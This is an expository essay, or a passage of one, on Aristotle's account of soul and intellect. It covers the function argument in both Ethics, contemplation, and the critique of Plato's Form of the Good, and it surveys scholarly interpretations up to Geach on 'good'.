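# Aristotle's function argument and the ranking of minds, from plants to the divine intellect

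## What did Aristotle mean by soul, activity and intellect?

Aristotle (384–322 BC) was a Greek philosopher from Macedon who studied at Plato's Academy in Athens and later ran his own school there, the Lyceum. He argued that the human good lies in using reason well. He also sorted living things by their powers, from plants, which feed, grow and reproduce, up to humans, who can also think. He held that the best activity is contemplation, which a divine mind performs without interruption. Philosophers still disagree about how these claims fit together, and later writers have used them to rank some beings above others and to defend the rule of some people over others.

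Aristotle never set all of this out in one place. His *Nicomachean Ethics* and *Eudemian Ethics* both ask what a good human life is, discuss many of the same topics, and have three books in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, scholars generally consider the *Nicomachean* the later and better version. It is also the only one of the two that gives a series of arguments that the philosopher's life is better than the politician's. *De Anima*, Latin for "On the Soul", contains his theory of the powers of living things. The *Metaphysics* describes the unmoved mover, an eternal and immaterial first cause of motion that Aristotle identifies with a divine intellect. The *Politics* discusses who should rule whom. Aristotle also spent years on biological research, mainly at Assos and on Lesbos, and his ethics draws on it more than a modern reader might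 expect.

### Soul

Aristotle's word for soul is *psyche*, by which he means the set of powers that make a body a living one, so plants have souls too. "Soul" is a slightly misleading translation because it can suggest a ghost that inhabits the body, or the mind alone. His psychology covers every living being, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Psychology* (2000) explains, and he also uses it to ask what life is.

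*De Anima II.1* defines soul in general as "the first actuality of an organic natural body". "Organic" means equipped with organs, and plants qualify, since roots take in food much as a mouth does. Aristotle explains "actuality" with two comparisons. If an axe were a living thing, its soul would be whatever makes it an axe, roughly its power to cut, and an object that had lost this power would be an axe in name only. If an eye were a whole animal, its soul would be sight, and a blind eye would be an eye only in the way that a painted one is. Aristotle adds that a real axe has no soul, because soul belongs to natural bodies, which have a source of motion and rest in themselves. On this view there is little point in asking whether soul and body are one thing or two, just as there is little point in asking it about a piece of wax and its shape.

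It seems to follow that the soul can't outlive the body, any more than the shape can outlive the wax. Aristotle accepts this for most of the soul, but he makes an exception for the intellect, or at least leaves room for one, and this led to many later difficulties. He writes that nothing about the intellect is clear yet, but that it seems to be a different kind of soul and that it alone might exist separately.

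### The three levels

The most basic power of soul is nutritive, and it covers feeding, growth and reproduction. Every mortal living thing has it, and plants have no other. Aristotle thinks living things reproduce in order to share in the everlasting and the divine as far as they can. A mortal thing can't last for ever, so it does this by leaving behind another of its own kind.

The power of perception makes a living thing an animal. All animals have at least the sense of touch, though many lack sight, hearing or smell. A creature that perceives also feels pleasure and pain, and therefore has appetites. Many animals can also move from place to place, but some cannot.

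The rational power, the capacity to reason and understand, is the rarest. Aristotle says that humans have it, as does any other being there may be of the same or "a more elevated sort". He doesn't say in that chapter what such a being would be.

These levels nest. *De Anima* II.3 compares them to a square, which potentially contains a triangle because a diagonal divides it into two. In the same way, the perceptive power contains the nutritive one, and a creature that reasons will also perceive and feed. The lower powers can exist without the higher ones, since a plant feeds without perceiving and a dog perceives without reasoning. Creatures with higher powers also need the nutritive one, partly because every living creature grows, matures and declines, and it can do none of this without food.

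Aristotle uses the same comparison to make a point about definition. A general account of "figure" fits triangles, squares and the rest, but a person who knew only that account would know very little geometry. He thinks it ludicrous to look for a general account of soul and stop there. One must also ask separately what the soul of a plant, a human or a beast is. The powers of a human soul are more closely united than they would be if it were a plant's soul with two extra layers on top. *Body and Soul in Aristotle* describes them as "not a mere conglomeration". Some scholars do treat an Aristotelian soul as a sum of capacities, though Aristotle seems to want a tighter unity.

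Aristotle restricts the nesting to perishable beings. Among these, whatever reasons also has all the other powers, but nothing in the chapter rules out an imperishable being that thinks and has no need to eat. The series is also an order of dependence, and Aristotle needs more than that to rank species by worth. A square contains a triangle, but the triangle is not a worse figure for having fewer sides.

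In *On the Generation of Animals*, Aristotle goes further and says that each animal embryo acquires the levels of soul in order. It first lives the life of a plant, then gains perception, and last becomes a member of its particular species. He finds reason difficult to explain, and concludes that it alone enters from outside and it alone is divine, because bodily activity has no connection with the activity of reason. This claim is much stronger than anything in the comparison with figures, and it fits poorly with his theory that the soul is to the body as shape is to wax.

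### Having a power and using it

A woman who knows geometry still has that knowledge when she is asleep, but she can't call on it. When she is awake and cooking dinner, she isn't using it, though she could start at any moment. She uses it when she turns her attention to a theorem and understands why it holds. The example is roughly Aristotle's. In discussing whether semen has a soul, he uses the case of a mathematician to show that a potential thing may be nearer to or further from its realisation.

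The technical words are *dunamis*, a capacity to do or undergo something, and *energeia*, activity, the exercise of a capacity. (In its strict sense *energeia* covers only what is complete at every moment, as seeing is, and excludes a process such as building a house, which remains incomplete until the house stands.)

*De Anima* II.5 compares the sleeping geometer with a person who has never studied. He too is a potential knower, but only because he belongs to a species that can learn. To become a geometer he must undergo a real change, in which learning replaces ignorance with knowledge, usually over many lessons. But when the geometer stops cooking and thinks about her theorem, she loses nothing and acquires nothing new. Aristotle says that she either isn't altered at all or is altered in a different sense, just as it would be odd to say that a builder is altered whenever he builds. He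 adds that leading someone from having knowledge to using it should be called something other than teaching.

A person can see only when something visible is in front of her, but she can think about what she knows whenever she wishes, provided nothing external gets in the way. This is because knowledge is of universals, which are in a way already in the soul.

This explains the phrase "first actuality". A sleeping animal is still alive and still has its soul. Having a soul is therefore like having knowledge, and being awake is like using it.

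Aristotle's word for happiness, *eudaimonia*, means living well and doing well over a whole life, not being in a pleasant mood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that happiness is virtuous *activity*, so someone who had every good quality but never exercised any of them would not be happy. Luck therefore matters too, because a person without friends, children or power will find few occasions to exercise the virtues and will achieve less on those occasions.

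### Virtue and what each kind of thinking grasps

Virtue, *arete*, is the excellence that lets a thing perform its function, or *ergon*, well. In the function argument, Aristotle identifies the human function as the activity of reason. Some human virtues, such as courage, justice and temperance, belong to character and perfect the part of us that can't itself reason but can follow reason. Others belong to the intellect. Aristotle says the nutritive part of the soul, which is responsible for digestion, has no virtue of this sort because whether it acts is not in its power.

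Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, one of the three books shared with the *Eudemian Ethics*, sets out the intellectual virtues. It divides the reasoning part of the soul in two by subject matter. We use one part to consider what can't be otherwise and the other to consider what can, including everything we might make or do. We deliberate only with the second part, because no one deliberates about what can't be otherwise. The work of both parts is truth, and Aristotle lists five states that reach it: art (skill in making things), scientific knowledge, practical wisdom, theoretical wisdom and intellect. He leaves out opinion because it can be mistaken.

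When the geometer proves that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles, she moves from one step to the next. This is discursive reasoning (*dianoia*), and the settled ability to produce such proofs is scientific knowledge. But proofs start from premises, and not every premise can have its own proof, so we must grasp the first premises in some other way.

Aristotle assigns the grasp of first principles to intellect, *nous*, and he argues by elimination. First principles can't be objects of scientific knowledge, since whatever is scientifically known can be demonstrated. He rules out art and practical wisdom because they deal with things that vary. He also rules out theoretical wisdom, because the wise person demonstrates at least some of what he knows, and that leaves only intellect. The argument establishes what intellect has to do if knowledge is to be possible, but leaves it rather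 obscure how intellect does it. Experience evidently plays a part. We reach first principles by induction, and Aristotle remarks that a boy may become a mathematician but not a philosopher or a student of nature, because the first principles of those subjects come from experience and he hasn't had enough of it. A few chapters later, Aristotle uses the word more loosely, so that intellect grasps the particular facts on which action depends as well as the first principles of proof.

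Theoretical wisdom, *sophia*, combines intellect with scientific knowledge, so the wise person knows both the first principles and what follows from them. It also concerns the highest objects. Aristotle thinks it would be strange to give first place to politics or practical wisdom, "since man is not the best thing in the world". Even if humans are the best of the animals, he says, other things are far more divine, most obviously the heavenly bodies. He opens *On the Soul* with a related thought, that one kind of knowledge may be more honourable than another because it is more exact or because its objects are more wonderful. In both passages he ranks knowledge by its quality or its objects, but he doesn't say that a person who has the higher kind is worth more than one who lacks it.

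Practical wisdom, *phronesis*, concerns human goods. A person who has it deliberates well about what makes a whole life good, whereas a doctor deliberates only about health. It requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meats are digestible but not which meats are light will cure nobody, and someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome will do better. Practical wisdom also requires good character, because vice distorts a person's view of what is worth aiming at. Clever people without good character can achieve whatever they aim at, including bad ends. On Aristotle's account, a mind may excel at either practical or theoretical wisdom and be poor at the other. His model of practical wisdom is the statesman Pericles. His examples of theoretical wisdom are the early philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras, who knew remarkable and divine things but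 could not see what was to their own advantage.

### Contemplation

The last term is *theoria*, contemplation, by which Aristotle means actively using understanding one already has, for its own sake. The English word misleadingly suggests musing or waiting quietly for an idea. A geometer contemplates in Aristotle's sense only after she has found a proof, when she holds the theorem in mind and understands why it must be true.

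Aristotle ranks using knowledge above searching for it. This follows from the distinctions already drawn, though modern readers, used to rewarding discovery, tend to find it backwards. *De Anima* compares having knowledge to sleeping and contemplating to waking, since contemplating is what someone with knowledge does when using it. Aristotle also observes that people do not inquire about things they know. They inquire to find something they lack, and they stop when they find it. If happiness is an activity we want only for itself, a search for knowledge seems a poor candidate, because its point lies in the knowledge it leads to. Using the knowledge has no such further point. Aristotle says that theoretical wisdom produces happiness as health produces health, not as medicine does. It makes a person happy by being possessed and exercised.

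Aristotle also uses the verb for more ordinary thinking. In *De Anima* the person who is "already contemplating" may only be attending to a letter A, which he recognises because he knows his grammar. In the *Ethics* Aristotle most prizes the exercise of theoretical wisdom, directed at the highest things. According to the George Mason University course notes *Nicomachean Ethics Book VI*, the Greek words *sophia* and *theoria* have no etymological connection, and any link between them is one of fact, not definition. This matters when asking which beings can contemplate, because understanding the first principles of the heavens is a much higher standard than recognising a letter.

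Suppose that using reason well makes a human life better. Would a being with more reason than any human also have a better life? If so, should that being count for more?

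## Does the function argument show what is good for a human being?

Aristotle argues in Book I, chapter 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that using reason well makes a human life good. He has already said that the highest good must be something we want for itself, and that we want everything else for its sake. Nearly everyone calls this good happiness, but some people take happiness to be pleasure and others wealth or honour, so agreeing on the name tells us very little about what the highest good is. Aristotle suggests that we might get further by asking what the function of a human being is.

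"Function" translates *ergon*, which can also mean "work" or "task". In Cleveland State University's *Happiness as the Goal of Human Life*, an English text of Book I, the argument takes up about a page. Its steps are roughly these:

1. If a thing has a function, its good and its doing well lie in that function. This is true of flute-players, sculptors and craftsmen generally.
2. Carpenters and shoemakers have functions, and so do eyes, hands and feet. A human being therefore has one too.
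3. The human function must be special to humans. That excludes nutrition and growth, which plants share, and perception, which horses and oxen share.
4. What remains is an active life of the part of us that has reason. The human function is therefore activity of soul that follows reason or at least involves it.
5. An excellent member of a kind has the same function as any other member, but performs it well. An excellent lyre-player plays the lyre, as other lyre-players do, and plays it well.
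6. To perform a function well is to perform it in accordance with the virtue that belongs to it.
7. The human good is therefore activity of soul in accordance with virtue, and if there are several virtues, in accordance with the best and most complete.
8. This activity must also fill a complete life, since one swallow does not make a spring.

The Greek word behind "active" in the fourth step is *praktike*, which some translators prefer to render as "practical". Pires de Oliveira (2020), in *The introduction of the moral psychology in the ergon argument*, objects that "practical" would exclude contemplation, which Aristotle later counts as a happy life. In the *Politics*, Aristotle says that thinking done for its own sake is more "active" than thinking done for results. The word probably means only that reason must be in use. Aristotle remarks a little later that even the strongest person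 present cannot win the Olympic crown without competing.

Korsgaard (2008) explains in *Aristotle's Function Argument* that Plato had already used an argument of this type in the *Republic*. Socrates says there that a thing's function is what one can do only with it, or best with it. He argues that the soul's function is to rule, deliberate and live, and that justice is the soul's virtue, so the just person lives well and is happy. Aristotle's version names no particular virtue, which makes it easier to accept but leaves him with more to prove afterwards.

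### Do the craftsmen and organs prove anything?

Aristotle asks two questions to support the claim that human beings have a function. Do the carpenter and the shoemaker have functions while a human being has none? And if the eye, hand and foot each have a function, doesn't the whole person have one too? Boise State University's *The Function Argument (Ethics I.7)* (2021), a teaching handout, turns these questions into premises: it would be absurd to grant functions to craftsmen and organs but not to human beings, since every craftsman is essentially a human being and the organs make up a human being.

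It isn't obviously absurd to say that human beings have no function. Shoemaking has a function because people want shoes, but nobody set up humanity to supply anything. Members of a group can also each have something that the group lacks, as every violinist in an orchestra has an instrument but the orchestra has no further instrument of its own. W. F. R. Hardie, whom Korsgaard quotes, replied to Aristotle that we may assign a function to man only if we think he is "an instrument designed for some use".

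Korsgaard points out that the questions may contain an argument. An eye has a function because of what sight does for the animal, so the functions of organs make sense only if the whole animal does something they contribute to. The same may be true of the trades. Shoemaking is worthwhile because shoes are useful in human life, and we couldn't call it worthwhile if there were no such thing as living well as a human being. Rachel Barney's *Aristotle's Argument for a Human Function* (2008) defends the craft examples along these lines.

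The argument from the parts of the body is better than an appeal to absurdity, but it supports only a modest conclusion. Eyes, hands and feet serve the life of the animal that has them. If that is what gives them functions, then the function of the whole animal is just to live the life of an animal of its kind. The argument doesn't show that the animal is useful to anything else.

Aristotle probably wouldn't want that further conclusion anyway. Scaltsas, in *Good, Reason and Objectivity in Aristotle*, notes that Aristotle explains tools and bodily parts by their role in something larger, so that a severed finger is not a real finger, nor a blind eye a real eye. But a human being is not part of a larger organism, and Aristotle suggests in the *Metaphysics* that a human being's end and essence may be the same thing. Borçin (2023), in *The Theoretical Underpinnings of Aristotle's Practical Philosophy*,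 agrees that humans don't exist for the sake of a larger whole, though she thinks the argument still depends on Aristotle's view that living things have natural ends. Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle's ethics draws its justification from his theoretical works. Borçin lists Terence Irwin and Jennifer Whiting among those who think it does, and Barney and John McDowell among those who think it stands by itself.

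Korsgaard's own reply to Hardie is that "function" means "how a thing does what it does", not its purpose. She draws this from the *Metaphysics*, where Aristotle first treats a thing's form as its shape, as with a bronze sphere, and later as the arrangement of parts that enables it to do what it characteristically does. Human beings do things by making rational choices, so that is their function, whether or not anyone designed them for it. Korsgaard says part of her defence shows only that the argument would have seemed natural to someone with Aristotle's metaphysics. Another part should appeal to anyone who accepts certain assumptions about reason and virtue, which she thinks are not obvious but "certainly not crazy".

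### Why should it matter what is distinctive of humans?

Aristotle sets aside nutrition and perception because other living things share them. Bernard Williams objected that many things are distinctive of humans, so one could as easily end up telling people to spend their time making fire, having sex regardless of the season, or killing things for fun. Robert Nozick asked whether we should concentrate on inventing jokes if only a sense of humour turned out to be unique to us. There is also the opposite problem of whether reasoning would stop being the human function if dolphins turned out to reason. Aristotle's own gods contemplate, so he can hardly mean that only humans use reason.

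Defenders usually reply that "special to" has some meaning other than "found only in". Whiting takes the Greek word, *idion*, to refer to the human essence. Scaltsas answers that nutrition and perception belong to the human essence too, yet Aristotle excludes them. McDowell suggests that *idion* describes what it is a thing's business to do, and Sarah Broadie suggests that it describes what the thing most truly is. Richard Kraut keeps the comparison with other species but limits it to animals, which answers the objection about gods but not the one about dolphins.

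The dolphin example seems to me a decisive objection to a literal reading, if that reading makes the human good depend on what other species can do.

Discovering that dolphins reason would not make a human life better or worse, so Aristotle's argument is stronger if uniqueness is only a clue to the activity he has in mind. His psychology distinguishes three kinds of life: nutrition and growth, perception, and reason. In a creature that reasons, reason influences the other two, as when people plan their meals and decide what to look at. Korsgaard's account fits this well. If rational choice is how humans do things, then making fire is one of the things they do through rational choice, rather than a rival candidate for the human function.

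Thomas Nagel asks a harder question: why should human flourishing involve only one of our essential capacities rather than the good working of all of them? Part of the answer is that reason influences the others. But digestion goes on largely without reason's help, so Aristotle has to treat good digestion as an aid to living well rather than a part of it.

Williams also objected that people use intelligence and tools to destroy each other, and that awareness of others' feelings makes cruelty possible as well as kindness. A torturer might reason superbly, and although Aristotle calls the excellent man's performance "good and noble", he has not yet argued that reasoning well and acting nobly go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar common complaint that even if living well takes some skills, it doesn't follow that those skills are justice, courage and temperance.

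Aristotle calls his conclusion an outline to be filled in later. He also expects his audience to have been brought up well, and so to enjoy acting justly already. Korsgaard thinks the function argument commits him to explaining how courage or temperance makes someone good at rational activity, since a virtue makes a thing good at its function. In *Aristotle on Function and Virtue* (2008), she finds five possible explanations in the *Ethics* and combines the most promising. The moral virtues let a person see correctly what is worth caring about, and her appetites and passions then respond to reasons. If that is right, the torturer reasons well about means but badly about what to do. But the case for this view depends on the later books, and I.7 alone would not persuade the torturer.

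### From a good human being to what is good for one

If a good human being is one who reasons well, we can still ask whether being one is good *for* her. Peter Glassen argued in *A Fallacy in Aristotle's Argument about the Good* (1957) that Aristotle shows only what a good human being is, but takes himself to have shown what is good for a human being. According to a blog post, *Aristotle and Immoralism* (2005), David Bostock seems to count this step as the most serious flaw in the *Ethics*, while other scholars aren't bothered by it at all.

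Being good of its kind can fail to be good for the thing itself. Aristotle says that a horse's virtue makes it good at running, carrying its rider and standing firm against the enemy, but Korsgaard observes that a skittish, unmanageable horse might escape the war and have a much better time. A pruning knife can be a good one even though nothing is good for it. Lee, in *The Function Argument in the Eudemian Ethics*, gives the example of a male spider whose mate eats him after mating. He has courted and reproduced as a good spider of his species should, but it is hard to believe that this was the best thing he could have done for himself.

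Whiting's *Aristotle's Function Argument: A Defense* (1988) replies by distinguishing what a thing is by nature from the roles it happens to fill. A flute-player would still exist if he gave up the flute, but not if he stopped being human. Playing well may therefore do him no good, and may even ruin his health, because what benefits him, as opposed to what merely helps with one of his projects, depends on his nature as a human being. So for living things, though not for tools or trades, doing well as a member of one's kind is connected to faring well.

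This reply answers the knife example, and the warhorse too, since carrying soldiers is a use people make of horses. The spider is harder, because he is a spider by nature. A defender of Whiting could say that a spider's good lies in his whole way of life, which being eaten cuts short. But a just person's life could be cut short in a similar way, if her justice gets her killed. The reply makes it reasonable to expect that a good human life will benefit the person who lives it. It doesn't guarantee this in every case, and it won't persuade someone who denies that her welfare depends on the kind of thing she is.

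Korsgaard tries to connect being a good human being with what is good for a human being by starting from the agent's point of view. On her account, a rational action expresses the agent's own view of what is worth doing and for what end. The human good consists in acting this way, not in a reward that follows from it. Unlike the warhorse, which serves its rider's ends, a person who chooses rationally serves ends that she herself thinks worthwhile. Kathleen Wilkes had already answered Glassen by appealing to practical wisdom. Lee objects to Wilkes's answer because Aristotle hasn't yet said anything about practical wisdom when he gives the argument in Book I.

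### Baker's reading: the best achievement

Baker (2015), in *The Concept of Ergon*, thinks that nearly everyone since the Middle Ages has misunderstood the argument by assuming that an *ergon* is always an activity. The *ergon* of an eye is seeing, but Aristotle says that the *ergon* of housebuilding is a house, "not housebuilding", and that the *ergon* of medicine is health. Baker thinks the word has the same meaning in each case, and that a thing's *ergon* is always the end for the sake of which it exists as the kind of thing it is. That end is an activity for some things and a product for others, just as the limit of a plane is a line and the limit of a line is a point, though "limit" means the same in both cases. Aspasius, whose second-century AD commentary on the *Ethics* is probably the earliest to survive, also gives a shoe as the *ergon* of shoemaking.

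Aristotle wants to find the best thing a human being can achieve in action. On the usual reading, the first step of his argument says that a sculptor's good lies in sculpting well. But the *Ethics* opens with the claim that where an activity has a product, the product is better than the activity, so the best thing a sculptor achieves is the sculpture rather than the sculpting. On Baker's reading, Aristotle reasons that a sculptor's best achievement is an excellent sculpture, a flute-player's is an excellent performance, and a human being's is the human *ergon*, done excellently. This is rational activity in accordance with virtue, and it is better still if it expresses the best virtue and lasts through a complete life.

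Baker also claims that only this reading explains why the human good has to be complete in itself. Living has no point at which it is finished, as building a house does. Barney takes a thing's good to be its flourishing as the kind of thing it is, which consists in performing its function well. Baker objects that a sculptor's flourishing would then be sculpting, which is done for the sake of something else, and it would be only a coincidence that human flourishing is not for the sake of anything else.

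On this reconstruction, Aristotle defines the human good from the start as the best thing that humans can achieve, rather than inferring what is good for someone from what makes her a good human. Glassen could still ask whether the best thing someone can achieve is always good for her. A doctor who stays to treat plague patients may achieve more than one who runs away. Aristotle can say that the human *ergon* is the activity of living and not a product left behind, so the doctor's achievement is at least part of her own life. But the definition doesn't settle whether that achievement is better for her than forty more years of a less admirable life.

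### The Eudemian version

Aristotle also gives a function argument in the *Eudemian Ethics* (II.1). Lee reconstructs it in thirty-one steps and thinks it avoids Glassen's objection altogether. Aristotle begins with all the goods that humans can achieve by acting. He then repeatedly divides them in two and keeps the better half, since happiness is the best of them.

Goods in the soul are better than goods outside it, because everyone thinks the end of life is wisdom, virtue, pleasure or some combination of these, all of which are in the soul. Within the soul, what a state or capacity is *for* is better than the state or capacity itself, as seeing is better than having sight. The best state produces the best activity, and examples such as cloaks, ships and houses show that a thing's best state is its virtue.

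Aristotle must then rule out the possibility that the soul's function is to make some product. He says that the soul's function is living and sleep is a kind of idleness. As Lee explains, a builder who has fallen asleep has still achieved his function if the house is standing, but a thinker who has fallen asleep is not thinking. The soul's function must therefore be an activity. Finally, whole virtue is better than a part of it, and a whole life is better than a part of one, so happiness is the activity of a complete life in accordance with complete virtue.

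The conclusion is close to the *Nicomachean* one, but Aristotle reaches it without saying what the specifically human function is. Living is the function of a plant's soul too, and he does not need to find anything peculiar to humans, so Williams's list of peculiarities does not undermine the argument. He also does not move from being a good human to achieving the human good, because he talks about the best achievable good throughout. Lee adds that the good in question is always good *for* something, since Aristotle says that each thing strives for its own good, as the eye does for sight and the body for health. One can still work out the human function at the end, but from what is best for humans rather than the reverse.

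This version of the argument depends on assumptions about value, some of which Lee admits may not appeal to modern readers. Aristotle treats what everyone believes about the goal of life as true. His opening division of goods into those inside and those outside the soul also rules out happiness being a mixture of the two. So a friend's happiness can't be part of one's own, and neither can the success of one's actions, if that success lies in their effects on the world. Many people would sooner reject the division than accept that. If Baker is right, the *Nicomachean* argument also starts from the best thing that humans can achieve, and the two versions are closer than Lee supposes.

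### A standard for human lives

Aristotle has a plausible standard for judging human lives if a person's good depends on the kind of being she is and reason shapes nearly everything human beings do. By this standard, a life goes well to the extent that the person uses reason well, in action or in thought, over a whole life. The standard is vague until he says what the virtues are, and it may not convince someone who sees an advantage in injustice.

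Neither version of the argument contains a premise about how much humans are worth compared with anything else. In the *Nicomachean* version, the only reason Aristotle gives for setting certain powers aside is that we share them with plants, horses or oxen. He doesn't call the powers or the animals low. The *Eudemian* version compares the value only of goods that a human being might achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes reason as what sets us apart from other species and gives us "the potential to live a better life". Aristotle would very likely agree, but he would need a separate argument. Being unable to reason doesn't make a horse a bad horse, and neither chapter establishes whether a good horse is worth less than a good human being.

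## Is there one standard of goodness for every kind of being?

To compare a good horse with a good human being, we need a standard that applies to both. Plato, Aristotle's teacher, believed there was one and called it the Form of the Good.

In Plato's theory, a Form is an unchanging, immaterial thing that makes many particular things alike and that we can grasp only by thinking. In *Eudemian Ethics* I.8, Aristotle reports the view that the Form of the Good is the first of goods, and that other things are good because they share in it and resemble it. On this view, nothing else would be good without the Form, but the Form exists separately from the things that share in it. In the *Republic*, Plato gives power to guardians who have "seen" the Good after a long education. Christopher Shields, in his draft chapter *A View of a View of the Good*, takes this to be a kind of seeing done with the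 intellect. Someone who had seen the Good could presumably judge a horse, a person and a star by the same standard.

### Aristotle's objections

Aristotle criticises this theory in *Nicomachean Ethics* I.6. He finds the task awkward because friends of his introduced the Forms, but he thinks a philosopher must put truth before friends.

One of Aristotle's arguments relies on his theory of categories, the most general ways of being something. We call things good in every category. His examples in the text from Cleveland State University include God and understanding among substances, the virtues among qualities, the moderate amount among quantities, and the right opportunity among times. He concludes that "good" has as many senses as "being" and can't name one thing present in every case. In *Goodness Across the Categories*, Shields calls this in some ways the deepest and most difficult argument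 of the chapter, partly because scholars dispute what Aristotle means when he says that "being" has many senses. In *Ma in che modo si dice il bene?*, Yarza objects that finding goods in different domains doesn't prove that the word changes its meaning. We can count three horses, three virtues and three opportunities, and "three" means the same each time.

Aristotle also argues that goods come in an order. Plato's followers did not posit a Form over things that come before and after one another, as numbers do. The *Eudemian Ethics* explains why. Double is the first multiple, but a separate Form of multiplicity would come before it. Since a good substance is prior to a good relation, there should be no Form over goods either. As Shields notes in *A Series of Goods*, this argument relies partly on the Platonists' own commitments, so a Platonist could escape it by giving up the rule against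 Forms for ordered series. The argument still shows that Aristotle thinks goods can stand in an order without sharing a common nature.

Aristotle then argues that if all goods had one Form, one science would study them all, but several sciences study goods even within a single category. Generals, for example, study the right moment in war, and doctors study the right moment in an illness. A Platonist could answer that there is a science of arithmetic even though merchants and sailors both use numbers. Shields, in *Goodness qua Goodness*, thinks Aristotle's reason is that a single science requires a single genus, and things with nothing in common don't form one. On that reading, the argument assumes that goods have no common nature, so it can't help to prove it. Aristotle also argues in *Metaphysics* IV that there is one science of being even though "being" has many senses, so the many senses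 of "good" need not rule out a science of goods.

Platonists spoke of the "good itself", and Aristotle asks what "itself" adds. The same definition fits the "human itself" and any particular human, so they don't differ in being human, and the good itself should not differ from other goods in being good. He adds that being eternal doesn't make the Form more good, because a thing that stays white for a long time is no whiter than one that is white for a day. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks lasting longer is the same as being better. But a Platonist can say that the Form is best because other things owe their goodness to it, and that its eternity is a separate fact.

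Aristotle argues that the theory fails even if it leaves out merely useful things and covers only goods that we pursue for themselves, such as intelligence, sight, and certain pleasures and honours. If these goods shared a Form, one account of goodness would fit them all, as one account of whiteness fits snow and white lead. But he says that honour, wisdom and pleasure are good in different ways. The dispute depends on this premise, which Aristotle asserts without much argument. A hedonist, who thinks that honour and wisdom are good only because they are pleasant, would reject it.

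His practical objection is more persuasive. Even if the Form existed, nobody could achieve or possess it, and ethics is about a good that people can achieve. He considers whether the Form might still be useful as a pattern, but he can't see how knowing it would help a weaver to weave. A doctor studies human health, or really the health of this patient, rather than health in general. Plato could fairly object to these examples, since he wanted rulers to know the Good, and rulers have to decide which crafts and ends deserve support. Aristotle thinks they can do this without the Form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wants ethics to be an autonomous field, in which understanding the good requires no expertise in any other field.

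The *Eudemian* chapter covers much of the same ground and adds a complaint about method. Some Platonists argued that justice and health are good by starting from numbers, which nobody would ordinarily call good. Aristotle would start from health, strength and temperance, which everyone admits are good. These consist in order and rest, he says, and unchanging things have more of both, so they must be good "in an even greater degree". This is surprising in an attack on a common standard, because order and rest look very much like one that applies to bodies, characters and stars.

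Shields reports in *Six Views of a View of a View of the Good* that some scholars find these arguments devastating and others find them pathetic. The nineteenth-century commentator J. A. Stewart found it hard to understand how a man of Aristotle's calibre could attack such a theory. Shields himself judges the main arguments "largely unsuccessful", but he thinks this is in a way lucky for Aristotle, because Aristotle's own ethics requires him to compare one good with another.

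### Analogy, or a common source

Aristotle suggests that goods may all derive from one good, all contribute to one good, or be related by analogy, in the way that sight in the body corresponds to reason in the soul. He doesn't think that "good" is merely ambiguous, as "bank" is, but he leaves it to another branch of philosophy to explain how goods are related.

An analogy of this kind compares relations. Sight does for the body what reason does for the soul, and we can call both good without finding any quality they share. This explains how one word can apply to so many different things, but it doesn't rank them. Fins do for a fish roughly what legs do for a horse, but we can't tell from this whether fins are better than legs.

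If all goods referred to one primary good as their common source, some might be closer to it than others, and we could rank them. Aristotle's usual example of this kind of reference is "healthy". A diet is healthy because it produces health and a complexion is healthy because it is a sign of health, so the different senses all refer to the health of a body. He says something similar about practical goods in *Eudemian Ethics* I.8, where the end explains why the means are good. Once we know what health is, for example, we can see why a certain food is wholesome. Aristotle seems to lean towards analogy, the only suggestion he illustrates in *Nicomachean Ethics* I.6, but he doesn't decide.

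### Humans, fishes and more divine beings

Kind-relative goodness is the view that what is good for a thing, or what makes it a good one, depends on the kind of thing it is. Aristotle comes close to stating it in *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.7 (in *The Intellectual Virtues*). He says that what is healthy or good differs for humans and fishes, whereas what is pale or straight is always the same. He infers that theoretical wisdom is the same for all but practical wisdom is not, since each species would need its own. He allows that animals with some foresight about their own lives have a kind of practical wisdom. Achtenberg (1991) explains in *The Role of the Ergon Argument in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics* that a thing's virtue completes it as the kind of thing it is, so things of different kinds also have different virtues.

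But in the same chapter, Aristotle denies that humans are the best thing in the world and calls other beings far more divine. So he compares kinds with one another almost immediately after saying that the good varies from kind to kind.

He can consistently say both, because "better" has more than one sense. The remark about fishes concerns what is good for each kind, and the remark about divine beings concerns which kinds are better. Clean water is good for a trout, and a trout that swims, feeds and breeds well is a good trout, but we can't infer from either whether a human being is a better kind of thing than a trout.

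This removes the contradiction, but Aristotle still needs a standard for comparing kinds. He briefly gives one in *Eudemian Ethics* I.7. He says that other animals are "inferior in nature to men", and that a horse, bird or fish can't be happy because its nature has no share in anything divine. A god, though, might well have a happiness of its own. One animal can still have a better life than another by sharing in good things in some other way. Aristotle therefore ranks kinds by their share in the divine without using that ranking to judge how well a particular horse is living. He promises to explain this later, but his translator, H. Rackham, notes that he never does.

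In *The Metaphysics of Goodness in the Ethics of Aristotle*, Baker (2017) argues that Aristotle believes in absolute goodness, and in an absolutely best being that makes everything else good by being its end. Richard Kraut and other modern Aristotelians recognise only goodness in a kind and goodness for something. Baker's best evidence is a passage in *Eudemian Ethics* VII.2, where Aristotle says that the virtue of something excellent by nature is "simply good", while the virtue of anything else is good only for that thing. Aristotle also says in the *Metaphysics* that we call someone a "good thief" only by stretching the word. If goodness were always relative to a kind, a thief could be good in the same straightforward sense as a doctor.

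This evidence makes it hard to read Aristotle as a pure relativist about kinds, but it doesn't establish a full ranking, since calling human nature good doesn't show that it is better than a trout's. Baker also has to explain why one form is better than another. He argues that any form is better than the matter that takes it on, but admits that this doesn't show why a human being's form is better than a slug's. For that he relies on the best being, at which everything aims. So Aristotle can keep both kind-relative goodness and his ranking if goods have a common source, but probably not if they are related only by analogy. Even with a common source, the ranking doesn't make what is good for humans good for fish, and Aristotle doesn't say in these chapters that a member of a better kind has a stronger claim to anything.

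### Geach on the word "good"

Some modern philosophers keep what Aristotle says about fishes but leave out the divine beings. The British philosopher Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), argued from the logic of adjectives. Suppose I can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with better eyesight can see that it is a car. Together we know that it is a red car. We could not learn that it is a good car by combining my observation that it is good with my friend's observation that it is a car. "Good" is attributive, like "big", so just as a big flea is not a big animal, a thing can be good only as a thing of some kind, on this view.

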